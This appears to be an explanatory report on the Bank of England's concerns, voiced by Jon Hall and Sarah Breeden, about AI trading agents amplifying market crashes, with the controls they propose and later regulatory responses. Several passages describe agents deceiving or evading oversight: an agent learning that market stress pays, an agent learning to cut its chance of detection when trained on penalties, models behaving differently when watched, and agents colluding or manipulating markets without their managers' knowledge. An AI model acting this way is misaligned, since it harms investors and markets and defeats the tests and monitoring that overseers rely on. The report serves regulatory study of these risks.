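Trading in individual shares broke down in a different way. Many firms had systems that stopped trading automatically after a sharp price move, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms paused or withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers left. Stop-loss orders from small investors added to the selling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled these trades.

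In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual accounts in the E-mini market to study who traded and when. They concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders as buy orders ran out. A later version of the paper found that these traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. The same behaviour that did little harm on the three previous days added to the fall on 6 May, so tests in a calm market might not have revealed the danger.

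None of this required deep learning, since the mutual fund's program followed a fixed rule. The high-frequency firms held small positions for short periods, but Hall worries that similar behaviour might spread to algorithms with much larger positions. In 2010, prices recovered because investors who thought shares were worth more came back to buy. In Hall's imagined market, Val has replaced many of those investors. If the agents that normally buy cheap assets are selling, a short pause may not bring enough buyers back.

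#### The UK bond crisis of 2022

The pension funds that had to sell UK government bonds in autumn 2022 were caught in a spiral that lasted days instead of minutes. Hall (2023) used their case in *With Leverage Comes Responsibility* to explain how leverage (the value of a fund's assets compared with its own money) changes as prices move.

Suppose a fund buys £100 of bonds with £25 of its own money and £75 of borrowed money, so its leverage is four. If the bonds lose 10% of their value, the fund has £90 of bonds and £15 of its own money, and its leverage rises to six. To return to four by selling bonds, it must sell £30 of them, a third of what it has left. If its investors can instead provide £7.50 in cash to repay some of the debt, it does not have to sell any. According to NIESR, Hall preferred this solution for the stability of the system, provided that investors kept enough cash, or assets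 they could easily sell, to meet such requests for cash.

The crisis shows that forced sellers need not agree about what an asset is worth, although it does not show how AI would behave. A pension fund could believe its bonds were cheap and still have to sell them. Val could be in the same position if its risk limits overrode its estimate of fair value. NIESR also reports that Hall's argument applies to any strategy that leads an investor to sell into a falling market, which would include an AI agent's use of a stop-loss limit.

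The E-mini recovered after a brief pause, but the bond market did not, and the Bank of England had to intervene. In 2025 Hall said this leaves the FPC to balance the resilience of private firms against the support that public institutions provide in a crisis. If firms with similar agents keep too little cash in reserve, public institutions have to provide more of that support.

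## What Hall asks of firms and regulators, and what has been done

Hall wants firms and regulators to control deep trading agents before a market starts to fail, because public support comes only after that. At the end of his 2024 speech, he proposed that firms test agents in simulated markets, limit their losses, train them to follow the regulators' rule book, and use stress tests to search for a hidden tendency to amplify shocks. He said he did not have perfect solutions and wanted to start a conversation.

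### Test markets, loss limits and kill switches

Before using an agent, a firm would put it in a simulated market, or sandbox, where other agents also trade and every order moves the price. Testers could then add a forced seller, remove the buyers and see whether the agent worsens the fall in price.

The firm would have to guess how its rivals' agents behave, since rivals have no reason to share them. An agent like Flo could also learn in the sandbox that amplifying market stress is profitable. Firms could reduce that risk by keeping testing separate from training, so that profits made in a test never change the agent's weights.

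For agents already in use, Hall wants stop-loss and other risk limits, managers who constantly watch for erratic behaviour, and a kill switch. Since 2018, UK rules on algorithmic trading have required firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. The US firm Knight Capital showed the need for this in August 2012, when a faulty software update made its system send millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million.

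These controls work best when one firm has a problem and the rest of the market is healthy. Hall warns that similar stop-loss limits can make many firms sell together, as in the example of the ten funds. A firm could instead stop an agent from adding to a losing position and let staff close it slowly, but this risks a larger loss.

A kill switch can also do harm if many firms use it at once. Suppose ten similar agents place 80% of the buy orders in a market, and a large sale would normally lower the price from 100 to 98. If firms switch off all ten, only a fifth of the orders remain, and the same sale might lower the price to about 90. Many firms' automatic pauses had a similar effect on individual shares in the 2010 flash crash. The switch also leaves the firm holding whatever the agent had bought, and someone must still decide when to sell it.

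### Training an agent on the rule book

Hall is cautiously optimistic that developers could train Flo to respect the rules on market abuse. He bases this on a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic gave a language model a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model drafted answers, criticised them against the principles and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and Anthropic used those judgements as a reward in training. Anthropic reported that the method made the model less harmful for a given level of helpfulness.

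The rule book of a regulator or an exchange would serve as a trading agent's constitution. Hall does not expect one solution to suit every firm. He wants managers to keep reinforcing the rules so the agent does not forget them, and to update the training whenever its behaviour departs from what the regulator intended.

The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic's model could read its principles and its own answers. A network that turns prices into orders can't read rules or criticise its trades in words, so its developers would need to translate the rules into numerical penalties or have a language model review the trades. Harmful answers can also often be recognised on their own, while whether a sell order is honest or manipulative may depend on its context.

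An agent trained with penalties may also learn to avoid detection. Suppose a manipulative trade earns 700 and the fine is 5,000. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is 1,000 and the trade loses 300 on average. If the agent finds a way to cut the chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to 500 and the trade earns 200 on average. Training on profit minus fines would therefore reward the agent for making detection less likely.

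Hall wants tests of whether an agent values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". Testers could run the agent in two simulated markets, one with obvious surveillance and one with none. If it manipulated prices only in the second, its training would have failed to make it value compliance. But the test works only if the agent cannot tell that the markets are simulated, and Hall notes that deception is an unsolved problem across AI safety.

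### Who answers for a trade that nobody ordered

Hall says that managers are responsible for what their trading agents do, as they are for the traders on a human desk. Researchers can summarise a network's behaviour by estimating how much each input contributed to its decisions, but one summary may fit several networks that would act differently in a crisis. Hall does not accept an inaccurate summary as an excuse. In his view, the manager chose a complex model over a simpler one and is responsible for any harm that comes from the difference. He suggests the less dangerous approach of using deep learning to discover trading signals and then putting them into more predictable algorithms, which he understood to be current practice in 2024.

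Hall points to the FCA's rules on market abuse, which already apply to managers whatever tools they use. The UK's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trades and orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. The FCA can impose a civil fine for this without proving intent. A firm could therefore be liable even if, as in the collusion experiments, nobody told its agent to manipulate the market. Criminal prosecution is harder because it depends on what a person intended or knew.

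Purpose still matters in civil cases, because a firm can defend a trade by showing legitimate reasons for it. Under the FCA's guidance, an aim of moving the price or inducing others to trade is a sign that the reasons were not legitimate. Investigators would struggle to establish such an aim from Flo's weights.

Flo's basic strategy may be lawful. If it predicts a forced sale from public information and sells first, its orders are genuine and it trades at its own risk. Pushing a price down to trigger another fund's sales would be harder to defend. When many agents like Val sell together, each firm may have followed the rules, in which case nobody is responsible for the combined effect.

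Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in late 2025 that the regulator would use existing rules, such as the senior managers regime, to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Under that regime, the regulator must show that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Nobody yet knows what a tribunal would consider reasonable for a deep trading agent. A manager who carried out every test Hall recommends might have a good defence even if the agent then caused a crash.

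### Stress tests that search for a hidden incentive

An ordinary stress test checks whether a firm would survive a shock. Flo would pass, because it makes money in a crisis. Hall wants tests that also reveal an agent's reaction function, including anything in it that might amplify shocks. Testers could run the same simulated shock with and without the agent. In the worked example with one forced seller, the comparison would show that Flo added 5 to the fall.

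Choosing the shocks is difficult because neural networks do not always behave smoothly. If a simple model copes with price falls of 10% and 20%, a tester can reasonably assume that it would cope with 15%. Hall warns that managers and regulators cannot make this assumption about a neural network. If an agent amplifies shocks in only one market condition out of every thousand, testers who try 1,000 conditions at random have a 37% chance of missing the problem. Hall therefore recommends adversarial techniques, in which testers (or another program) keep adjusting the scenario towards whatever makes the agent behave worst.

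Hall wants testing to continue for as long as an agent trades, because an agent that has passed its tests may later forget its training as it keeps learning, or may change through contact with other agents.

He also expected the FPC to use system-wide stress tests, the first of which the Bank was running in 2024. In these tests, firms say how they would react to a shock, then respond again after learning what others would do. Staff at a firm that used Flo could only guess how Flo would react, so the Bank would get a better answer by running the agent.

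### From a personal warning to the Bank's own view

Within a year, the FPC had adopted Hall's argument about Flo. In April 2025 it warned that AI models might learn that stress raises their profits and then act to make stress more likely, according to The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025). It also said they might exploit weaknesses in other trading firms, and might collude or manipulate markets without their managers' intent or knowledge. This was the committee's official position, whereas Hall had spoken only for himself in 2024. The FPC was describing a possibility, and added no evidence that any agent had behaved this way.

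On 15 October 2025 Hall gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. He said the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Future risks might include herding and closer links between important markets, such as the UK government bond market. Hall said the Bank's job for now was to monitor, which included asking whether its own expectations were wrong. If the Bank found a problem, it would usually raise it with the firms first and then with regulators.

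The MPs accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. They recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She listed the Bank's surveys, supervision and meetings with firms. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and, in a footnote, referred the MPs to Hall's evidence on the subject.

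But Breeden did not promise the test the MPs had asked for. The Bank was instead studying how AI might affect the economy and markets, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries' authorities to simulate herding by trading agents. She said the simulations might also explore how an agent's objective function could take account of public policy, which is close to Hall's idea of training agents on the rule book. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" (Bruce, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Six months later the Bank was still only considering a stress test of AI's effects (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026).

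### Stopping the whole market

In *Agents of change*, a speech to the ECB's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She feared that agents might react similarly to the same trigger, especially if their objectives drifted from the original goals or from public policy.

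Hall's kill switch would stop a single firm's agent. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Switching off only the agents could leave the remaining sellers without buyers. A circuit breaker avoids this danger because it pauses trading for everyone.

A pause helps only if buyers come back afterwards, as they did in 2010. It does not give cash to a fund that must repay a loan, so the fund may sell something else in a market that is still open. Trading in UK government bonds would be especially hard to pause because it happens mainly through dealers, not on one central exchange. In "Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility" (1994), the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who expect a halt may rush to trade before it, which can make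 prices more volatile. An agent like Flo could learn to profit from that rush.

Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything that agents do. This is consistent with Hall's approach, which makes managers responsible for an agent without asking them to approve each trade. According to *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, from the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞, she compared AI models at the same event to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, and insisted that a human must answer for the model. If models behave differently when watched, all three of Hall's proposals become harder to carry out, since each depends on tests or monitoring.

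### How much agents do in late 2026

Hall said in his speech that the Bank and the FCA would soon survey firms about machine learning. The results were published in November 2024 in Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 75% of firms were using AI. The next survey, Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), was published on 26 October 2026 and included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Firms could report more than one kind of agent.

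| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except where an action needs human approval | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

No more than 9% of surveyed firms were using agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or planned to within the next year. This supports Hall's statement that he was describing the future. But the survey included insurers and other firms that may do little trading, so the share among trading firms could be higher. It also counted firms rather than trades, and one large fund could affect a market more than dozens of small ones.

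The largest firms seem equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

The survey results on oversight are less reassuring. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms had policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half monitored their systems continuously, which Hall considers essential for a trading agent. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Few managers could therefore meet Hall's demand that they understand a model beyond a simplified account of it.

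#### Project Logos

The herding simulations that Breeden described to MPs are part of Project Logos, which the Bank runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), researchers will put portfolio managers based on large language models into a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the AI managers interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The comparison matters because if both kinds sold at once, the cause might be a shared constraint rather than the AI.

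A project poster, also titled *Project Logos*, adds the aims of examining amplification under stress and exploring ways to shape the agents' behaviour, both of which bear directly on Hall's proposals. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has posted no results on its project page.

The design suits Hall's worry about Val better than his worry about Flo. A language model can manage a portfolio by reasoning about the news without having learned from its own trading profits, so the project may not show whether an agent trained on profit would learn to amplify stress.

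#### The FPC's judgement in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, two weeks after Hall's latest speech on trading agents, the FPC published its *Financial Stability Report*. The committee judged that firms still made only limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It called for stronger safeguards as firms give agents more authority and independence. It also warned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its designers intended.

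The committee had more reason for concern than in 2025. The Bank of England says in the report's summary that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and when they interact. The summary also describes a more familiar kind of amplification, by hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. Their efforts to cut that borrowing seem to have helped push up French government bond yields.
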